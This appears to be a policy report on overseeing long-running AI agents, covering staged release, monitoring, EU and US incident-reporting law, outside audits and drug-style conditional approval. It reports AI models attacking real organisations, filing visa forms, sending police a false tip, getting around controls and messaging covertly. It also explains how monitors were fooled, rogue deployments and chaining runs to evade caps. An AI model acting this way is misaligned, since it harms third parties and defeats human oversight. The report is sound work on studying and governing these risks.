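| GPT-5.6, selected partners | 13 days | None stated | Commerce Department, with the White House | Not public |
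| Anthropic's wait before capabilities research | 14 days | None stated | Anthropic | The end of the 14 days |

### The cost of waiting

OpenAI complied with the GPT-5.6 arrangement but objected to it. It argued that such government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. Developers also worry about falling behind rivals. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

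Staged access delayed ordinary customers' use of GPT-5.6 by 13 days after its preview. This was a modest delay, about 15% of the 88 days it spent as OpenAI's newest model before its successors arrived. Network defenders don't have to wait if the developer chooses them as partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

A better argument against staging is that the developer may learn very little from it. If partners give the model only short tasks, the public waits and nobody learns how the model behaves in long runs. Ordinary customers might start more long runs in a day than 50 partners would in a month.

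Releasing a model to everyone at once is especially risky if its failures come late. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 week-long runs fails on the sixth day, and that customers start 100,000 such runs on launch day. About 100 runs will then fail on the sixth day, leaving little time to learn from the first failure. If partners had completed 3,000 such runs before launch, the developer would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

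Those 3,000 runs would cost about $9 million at the gotree rate, though partners would already be paying for some of them as part of their ordinary work. If all the runs began together, the stage would take nine days, including two for analysis. That is a reasonable delay for a model that customers will leave running unattended for a week at a time. A two-month stage that doesn't require any long runs is much harder to justify.

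## What can monitoring after release catch, and how quickly?

Monitoring has no fixed end date, so it can catch behaviour that begins later than any review could last, though by then the agent is working on a customer's real systems. If software watches a run as it happens and can stop it, monitoring can catch a failure within the hour it occurs, even 300 hours in. Companies that only searched their records afterwards have taken months to notice serious failures.

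### How trajectory-level monitoring works

A monitor is software, often another language model, that receives a copy of what an agent does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to give the monitor the limits of the task. The monitor needs those limits because whether an action such as deleting a file is allowed can depend on the task. A trajectory-level monitor also takes the earlier part of the run into account.

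Companies respond to alarms differently. OpenAI's monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false. Anthropic's new monitor for test environments blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Pausing makes sense for ordinary work, because often only the user knows what they wanted. Blocking is better for hacking tests, where one action on the open internet can do damage. Companies also use offline monitors, which search the records of finished runs, too late to stop anything, but can find failures that nobody noticed at the time.

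False alarms are disruptive in long runs. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm every 200 hours on average. A 200-hour run then has a 63% chance of being paused needlessly at least once, and if that happens at night, the agent may sit idle until morning. If real misbehaviour occurs once in 10,000 hours, users will see 50 false alarms for every real one, and many will learn to click "continue" without looking.

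Similarly, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer.

Companies can reduce human review by checking transcripts in two stages. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents like its models' attacks on real organisations, a simple first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A failure that left no such signs would not have reached Claude.

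Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the four incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But new offline monitors for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four. As with OpenAI's replay, the good results may be too optimistic, because Anthropic already knew about these failures.

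METR found that companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks current models would find this very hard, because they plan difficult tasks in readable text. If the monitors could have read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

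This safeguard works only as long as the model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reasons. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise that reasoning during training, because doing so could teach the model to hide it. However, Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised reasoning in a fraction of its training runs.

Monitoring can also show whether the risk rises during a run, which twenty long test runs could not. Suppose customers start 100,000 runs and 10,000 of them reach the hundredth hour. If the monitor finds 20 real cases in the first hour and 20 in the hundredth, the risk per run is ten times as high in the hundredth hour as in the first. To see the increase, the developer has to divide the cases in each hour by the number of runs still going.

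### From the first attack to the repair

In July, Anthropic disclosed three attacks on real organisations. It has published enough dates to trace this group of failures from start to finish.

| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | April to July 24 | At least 85 days |
| Reporting | July 24 to July 27 (notices to the victims) and July 30 (publication) | 3 and 6 days |
| Diagnosis | July 24 to September 9 | 47 days |
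| Fix | July 24 to August 31 at the latest | Up to 38 days |
| Roll-out | Still incomplete on August 31 | More than 38 days |

Noticing the attacks was the slowest step. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. If it had sampled 10% of runs at random, it would have had only about an even chance of including at least one of the seven runs in which a model attacked a real system.

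Anthropic acted quickly once it began the search. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, then built the monitor that blocks actions and moved high-risk tests to better-isolated machines. By August 31 its hacking tests were running again, but some training environments still needed a manual review or an updated monitor.

These repairs were mostly to the systems around the models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause to remove.

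The models in these tests ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so a similar failure in a customer's run might be discovered sooner. Another set of incidents suggests that the repair was too narrow. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test submitted one US visa application in May and 19 in August, through a public form. It submitted the August applications while the company was strengthening its hacking tests. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on October 8. The department had processed none of the applications.

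In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It had been told to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was dated July 18 and that the police, who had marked it as spam, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

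### The European deadlines

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

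*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these duties into procedures. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Google and OpenAI agreed to it and Meta refused, according to the technology news site ITPro, though the Act still binds Meta.

Under the Code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. The developer generally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the duties to track, document and correct serious incidents apply throughout a model's life. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm.

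| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

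The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so they don't limit how long it can go unnoticed, which was the longest delay in Anthropic's case. Under the five-day rule, Anthropic would have had until July 29 to report the April attack, even though at least 85 days had passed before anyone noticed it. The rule may not have applied, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

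The Commission has also been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that enforcement starts in 2027 for models on the market before the duties began.

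The Act doesn't fix the length of such an evaluation, so the Commission could let a model work for two months if it had a reason to. But the Commission can open an evaluation only to investigate systemic risks or to check a developer's compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question. It is therefore more likely to follow up a suspected failure than to look for an unknown one.

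### Does a harmless failure count?

If an agent ignores a restriction for three days but happens to cause no damage, this is almost certainly not a "serious incident" under the AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Some details of the reporting duty are uncertain. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers a separate reporting duty, for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the duty for general-purpose models.

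Mythos 5's attack, in which it entered a security company's database, would be a strong candidate for the five-day rule if it happened in a customer's run. The disguised credential that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model would probably not qualify, and neither would the visa applications, which had no effect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases like these even though it describes them as having "minimal real-world impact".

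A narrow definition is useful because the AI Office could not read all the reports if developers had to file one for every ignored instruction in millions of runs. But harmless failures are often the first sign of a tendency that will later do harm. Instead of reporting each failure, developers could regularly send regulators the number of real alarms per 1,000 agent-hours, grouped by how long each run had lasted. Regulators could then see a risk that rises late in runs before it hurts anyone.

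### State laws and the White House

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering a failure that causes no harm. Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

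Most kinds of critical safety incident in the California law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody was harmed, but only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

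OpenAI's long-running model got around a control, but it told the user what it was doing. A developer could easily conclude that the model had deceived nobody and that the risk of catastrophe was no higher. The law would more clearly cover a model that secretly switched off its monitoring on the fifth day of a run, if the developer found out.

California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months by default. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. As enacted, it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

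The federal government demanded faster reports after the visa applications came to light. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, said on October 9 that companies must disclose incidents "immediately" and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues observe that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, will build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches and other problems. The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting.

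### Assessing the company instead of the model

METR argues that outside assessors should examine a whole company periodically, which it considers much more promising for addressing misalignment than the current practice of assessing each model at release. A periodic assessment can cover internal tests like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, for which a release review comes too late. Companies also reuse their monitoring from one model to the next, so finding a weakness in it may prevent failures in future models. And since the assessment isn't tied to a launch, the assessor can take longer without delaying a product.

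METR tried this from February 16 to March 16, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

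METR assessed whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It considered whether agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It gave little weight to standard tests of propensity and relied more on real incidents, including agents' cheating in its own tests. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

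The companies could not veto the report, but they approved which of their own non-public information METR could include. METR flagged a redaction only if it thought the missing material mattered a great deal to its conclusions. Each company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it gave that approval. METR sent a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response to comments.

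METR acknowledges that depending on the companies' goodwill affected its report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Customers therefore can't use the report to find out which company has the weakest monitoring.

However, METR has publicly criticised a single company. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report, with access to some non-public material, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

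Periodic assessments also have gaps. METR tentatively planned the next one for late 2026, and in the meantime OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and then replaced it. A company also can't tell assessors about something it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's records already contained the January attack when the pilot began, but the company didn't discover it until August.

METR's later agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents may avoid this problem. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. For failures that develop over many days, the right to search a company's records is probably more useful than another month of access to the model.

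### Auditors by the end of the year

Six companies have promised more permanent outside checking. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, whose AI business is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them.

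The companies did not set dates for the accord's commitments until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have now agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold the first board review by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the commitments remain voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

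The auditors could help a lot with long runs, because under the accord they are meant to assess whether monitoring works. An auditor could plant a harmless imitation of a known failure on the fifth day of a run and time how long someone takes to stop the agent. The auditor could repeat this at different hours and count the false alarms. That would give the public a figure for the delay in noticing a failure, which no law limits. However, the accord's four layers don't specify a method, and an auditor who only reads the company's written policies would learn much less. The company also chooses the auditor, so it could pick an undemanding one.

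### Beyond the reach of a monitor

Some harm happens too fast for an alert to help. The malicious software that Mythos 5 published did its damage in about an hour, before the code library's own security system removed it. An employee who took an hour to respond to a monitor's alert would have made little difference. Only software that blocks an action before it takes effect can prevent this kind of harm. Developers could limit false alarms by blocking only actions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing or deleting, and reviewing the others afterwards.

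Developers also can't see most of what happens inside a customer's systems. A developer that hosts a model can check the text that passes through its servers, as far as its privacy terms allow. It can't tell from that text whether a file the agent deleted belonged to another team, or whether a manager had approved the deletion by phone. Anthropic had this difficulty even with close partners, and it says its monitoring missed third-party tests "above all". It now asks those partners to run their own monitors. Many customers would need to do the same, but a small business may have nobody available to respond to an alarm overnight.

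Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer receives no transcripts from those runs, can't pause them and can't add a better monitor later. It also can't delete the copies others have downloaded, and an order from the European Commission to take the model off the market wouldn't delete them either. For these models, the review before release is the last chance to hold back every copy.

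## Can approval be made conditional?

A regulator could approve a model for runs of up to a day and allow longer ones once tests support them. Drug regulators have made similar compromises for decades, because some side effects take longer to appear than any practical trial lasts. Their experience suggests that companies will often be late finishing the follow-up studies they promised unless regulators penalise delays.

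### How long drug companies follow patients

*The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), known as ICH E1, sets out the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) standard for drugs that people take for more than six months to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening. European and Japanese regulators also adopted the guideline.

Before approving a drug, regulators usually expect the company to have treated 300 to 600 patients for six months and at least 100 for a year. About 1,500 people should have taken the drug in all, many of them only briefly. The regulators chose six months because most side effects appear within the first few months. They added the year-long group because a few serious side effects may start later or become more common with time.

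The figure of 100 patients fits the rule of three. If none of them has a serious side effect during the year, the true rate is probably no higher than 3%. The regulators conceded that they chose the number largely by judgement, because they had incomplete information about how side effects depend on the length of treatment. They also did not expect trials to measure anything that affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

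The length of a trial under the guideline depends on how long patients will take the drug. An AI reviewer following the same principle would run some agents for as long as customers will run them. Drug companies also need larger or longer studies if there is a particular reason to fear late effects, such as results in animals or problems with a related drug. The obvious equivalent for AI is an earlier model that misbehaved late in its runs.

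Companies can usually apply for approval with six-month results. The United States and Japan require the 12-month results before approval, but the European Union accepts them afterwards.

### Approvals close to a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for faster decisions. The agency promises to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

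In March 2008, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs had more safety problems if the FDA approved them shortly before a deadline. The FDA pointed out mistakes, and Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 14% of the near-deadline drugs in the original study later received the FDA's most severe warning or left the market, compared with 3% of the others. It gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

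That is roughly 13 drugs against 11. With so few cases, the four or five warnings that Carpenter admitted missing could noticeably change the result. He replied that many warnings were missing from the FDA's own records too.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the original numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, added that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected figures were approved then, which suggests that the two sides were using different data or different definitions of "just before".

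In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same link in a longer series of approvals. They suspect that deadlines rush the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label warnings and the risk-management plan. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so each side was defending its own work.

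*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), a later study by a different group, supports Carpenter. It followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. New safety problems emerged for 32% of them, the first typically 4.2 years after approval. Drugs approved near the FDA's review deadline had 1.9 times the rate of problems of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others.

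A short review is not in itself a bad sign, perhaps because reviewers finish quickly when the evidence is clear. A deadline that arrives while questions are still open may be more dangerous. For example, a long autonomous run might still be going on day 29 of a 30-day review. Conditional approval would let the reviewer approve the model only for the run lengths already tested, instead of having to either block it or ignore the unfinished run.

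### Studies that companies promise to finish later

The FDA approves some drugs conditionally. Under its accelerated approval programme, a company may sell a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks, if it promises a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 100 of these trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021. Companies missed the deadline for 54 of them, although the FDA had typically allowed several years. Of the late trials, 27 finished about a year behind schedule and 24 were still incomplete, typically 1.8 years after they were due.

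*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, gives a lower figure. Of 104 approvals with unfinished trials, 35 had at least one that was overdue. This count leaves out trials that companies finished late. Four approvals had trials between 5 and nearly 12 years overdue. The government's health programmes spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

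A delay in earning full approval can be a warning sign. According to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, cancer drugs took longer to earn full approval if they had shown little benefit or raised safety concerns at the start. A company has little reason to hurry a study that may lead to the loss of its product. Withdrawal is also slow. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* counts 31 withdrawals among 167 approved uses, typically 3.8 years after approval.

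Deshmukh and colleagues note that companies faced few consequences for delay. A 2022 law gave the FDA more power to ensure that a trial is under way before it approves a drug, and requires companies to report their progress every six months. An AI regulator could copy the first provision by refusing to approve a model until its long runs have started.

### Easier to recall, harder to track

AI regulators have some advantages over drug regulators. Learning what a year of treatment does takes at least a year, but an AI developer can complete hundreds of seven-day runs in a week by running them in parallel. A developer that hosts its own model can also change or withdraw it within hours, while a drug company has to recover its product from pharmacies and patients' homes.

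But a drug's formula stays the same, while a developer may change a model every few weeks. Customers also connect the model to new tools and to scaffolds that manage memory differently. Any of these changes can make evidence about long runs out of date. If that evidence came as slowly as evidence on drugs does under accelerated approval, it would arrive years after the developer had replaced the model.

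A rare drug side effect usually harms a few people at a time because patients differ. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so if an outage at a popular online service leads one agent to break its rules, thousands of others may do the same within the hour. Unlike a drug, a model may also be able to recognise that it is being tested.

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier models, but should build the necessary expertise first. Drug regulation is a reasonable template for the order of steps, with some long exposure before approval and more after, but it is a poor guide to how long each step should take.

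### Conditions an approval could carry

The most direct condition is a cap on how long an agent can run unattended. The agent would have to stop after, say, 24 hours and wait until a person had reviewed its work and let it continue. The cap would rise as evidence from longer runs accumulated. Software outside the agent should enforce the cap, because agents sometimes try to get around restrictions that stop them from finishing a task.

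A 24-hour cap would not have prevented most of the failures described earlier. Claude Mythos 5, for example, planned its attack within its first 69 actions. The cap might have stopped Anthropic's research model, which began looking for other targets after its practice machine shut down at 24 hours. Because a cap limits only harm that comes late in a run, the review still has to catch behaviour that causes harm earlier.

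The developer would also have to give the regulator results from longer test runs by a fixed date. If it missed the deadline, the permission would expire, or the cap would return to the last length it had tested. This would reverse the incentive in accelerated approval, where a company can keep selling a drug while the trial is delayed.

The review should reopen before the expiry date if there is a new version of the model or a change to how the scaffold condenses its memory. It should also reopen if the rate of real alarms late in customers' runs rises, even if no one has been harmed.

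Finally, the developer should show that it can roll back to an older model. This is harder in the middle of a long run, because the older model inherits the newer model's files and record, and Menon and colleagues found that models can continue bad habits inherited this way. It would be safer to stop the run, save its files and wait for a person. The developer could practise on a few hundred live test agents and report how many it stopped, how quickly, and what the agents had left running on other machines.

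### From 24 hours to seven days

Suppose a regulator will allow seven-day runs if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of them include a serious unauthorised action. The developer has already completed 300 one-day runs on different tasks without a failure.

Those one-day runs are not enough, because they only show that the failure rate is below about 1% per day. If every hour is equally risky, up to 6.8% of seven-day runs could still go wrong. If the risk per hour grows with the square of the time elapsed, as in the earlier examples, up to 97% could. The developer would need about 100,000 clean one-day runs to bring that second limit down to 1%, and someone would still have to know that the risk grows no faster than the square of the time elapsed.

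Testing seven-day runs directly is much cheaper. About 300 clean runs would meet the standard, and they would take 50,400 agent-hours and cost roughly $900,000 at the gotree rate.

This test would reject some good models. A model that fails in only 1 of every 1,000 seven-day runs would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. The regulator could instead plan 474 runs and allow one failure. That test is equally strict, but the good model would pass it 92% of the time instead of 74%. The extra runs would cost about $500,000.

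The developer could also learn whether the length of the run causes the failures by giving the same 300 tasks to agents that work in seven separate one-day runs, with a person checking in between. The FDA guideline notes that without a comparison group, it is harder to tell whether a drug caused a side effect. If nine of the long runs failed and only one of the divided ones did, the probability of a split at least that lopsided in that direction would be about 1% if run length made no difference.

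| Stage | Cap | What the developer must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 24 hours | Completed 300 clean one-day runs, started the seven-day runs and practised a rollback |
| Three weeks later | 7 days | Passed the seven-day test and spent two weeks examining the trajectories |
| 90 days after that | 7 days if the regulator renews it, otherwise 24 hours | Reported on at least 3,000 monitored seven-day runs by customers |

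Customers' runs would allow a stricter standard because there would be more of them. The regulator might bring back the 24-hour cap if 8 or more of the first 3,000 runs failed. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, bad luck would bring the cap back only about 1% of the time. If the rate were 5 in 1,000, the cap would return 98% of the time.

A model that failed the seven-day test could stay limited to 24 hours for a long time. Anthropic took 47 days to diagnose its models' attacks on real organisations. If a developer took as long, and also needed a second week of runs and two weeks to examine them, it would finish 75 days after starting the first test. By then its next model might be almost ready.

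### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The United States came closest to revoking an approval in June 2026. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the government ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version for partners. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that day.

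The cause was that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, not anything the model did in a long autonomous run. They used this method to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with such a narrow weakness, new releases would essentially stop.

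Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique. It blocks more than 99% of attempts and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On June 26, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the public got the model back on July 1, after 19 days without it.

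The return came with conditions of a sort. The Center for AI Safety reports that, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. The reported terms include no expiry date, no numerical test and no limit on how long agents may run.

The episode shows how much disruption a total withdrawal causes when a narrower restriction might be enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that customers who had built Fable 5 into their own products faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. The law firm advised companies to find every system that called the model, including those that switch to the newest version automatically, and to check whether a substitute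 needed its own review. If a model misbehaved only after three days of work, a regulator with the power to cap the length of runs could limit them to two days and leave most customers unaffected.

### Who could impose a cap?

No US agency has clear power to make approval conditional. The June executive order rules out mandatory licensing under its review scheme, so a developer would have to accept a cap voluntarily. It might well agree if the alternative were a longer delay.

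Export controls are a poor substitute. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the United States using them against a particular frontier model, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. The Commerce Department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. It also treated access to the model as a "release" of technology, though customers who query Fable 5 never see its weights or source code. The department had previously said that potential access to technology is not a release.

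The department could answer that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable 5's replies and so extract some of its technology. But the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on June 23. Even if the government won, export law concerns who receives a technology, so it would be poorly suited to limiting how long an American company leaves an agent running in the United States.

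The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced on July 23, would give the government legal power to restrict a frontier model through a provisional order lasting 45 days or a final order lasting 90. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, officials could renew a final order only after a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and in court. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees.

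A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan reported in mid-September that no bill text was public and that the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

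The restriction in the FRONTIER Act expires if officials do nothing, whereas the permission in the table's scheme shrinks if the developer does nothing. The late drug trials are a good argument for a shrinking permission, because the developer controls how fast the tests get done. The best argument for an expiring restriction is the risk of abuse. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own.

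A law could deal with both problems. The developer would have to supply the evidence by a fixed date, and the cap would rise automatically if officials failed to rule on complete evidence within, say, 14 days. Publishing the pass mark would also make it harder for officials to favour one company. The European Commission would need less new law, since it can already restrict models on the market.

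### Runs in a chain

A user could evade a 24-hour cap by ending the run after 23 hours and starting another with the same files and notes. Restarting would be safer than one long run if nothing carried over between runs. If the risk per hour grows with the square of the time elapsed, seven fresh one-day runs together carry about 1/49 of the risk of a single seven-day run. But if the second agent reads the first one's notes, some of the accumulated risk may carry over, and nobody has measured how much.

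It would therefore make sense to count the time since a person last examined the work, across all runs. The count would also have to include any agents that the original agent starts. Otherwise, an agent in its 23rd hour could hand the job to a new agent with a full 24 hours left.

A developer can apply such a rule fairly easily in its own programming app, where it sees each run begin and end. But many customers use their own scaffolds, which send the model a series of separate requests. The developer could often recognise that these belong to one run because each request repeats much of the earlier text. It would lose track if the customer split the work between several accounts or switched to another company's model halfway through.

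Customers could enforce the cap better themselves by giving agents access credentials that expire after 24 hours unless a named employee renews them. An agent without valid credentials can do little harm, whichever model controls it. The employee might renew them without reading anything, so an auditor would have to check for that.

No cap on the length of single runs would have prevented what happened inside OpenAI, where agents passed messages through a shared software system for more than two months. To limit that kind of risk, the company would also have had to clear or inspect the shared system regularly.

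### Cost and competition with China

The testing in the example is cheap for a large developer. A cap would also affect few users at first, because most runs are short. It would hurt customers with the most ambitious projects, such as rebuilding a large program over 19 days. A regulator could exempt runs in a sealed environment with no internet access, and those runs would also produce useful evidence.

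Smaller developers would find it harder to spend a million dollars or more on each new model. The FRONTIER Act's duties, which include independent audits and continuing assessments, vary with the size of the developer, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Requirements for long-run tests could also vary with size, but a small company's agent can delete a database just as a large company's can, so government funding for test runs would be better than a lower standard.

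Competition with China has already limited what the US government will ask for. Roll Call (2026) reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, and that Trump did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The concern is reasonable, because customers who want month-long runs could switch to a Chinese open model with no cap on run length. The American rule would then cost a US company the sale without making anyone safer.

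But they would give up a stronger model to avoid a restriction that might last three weeks and would not affect shorter runs. When the government acted against Fable 5, customers lost access to the whole model for almost three weeks.
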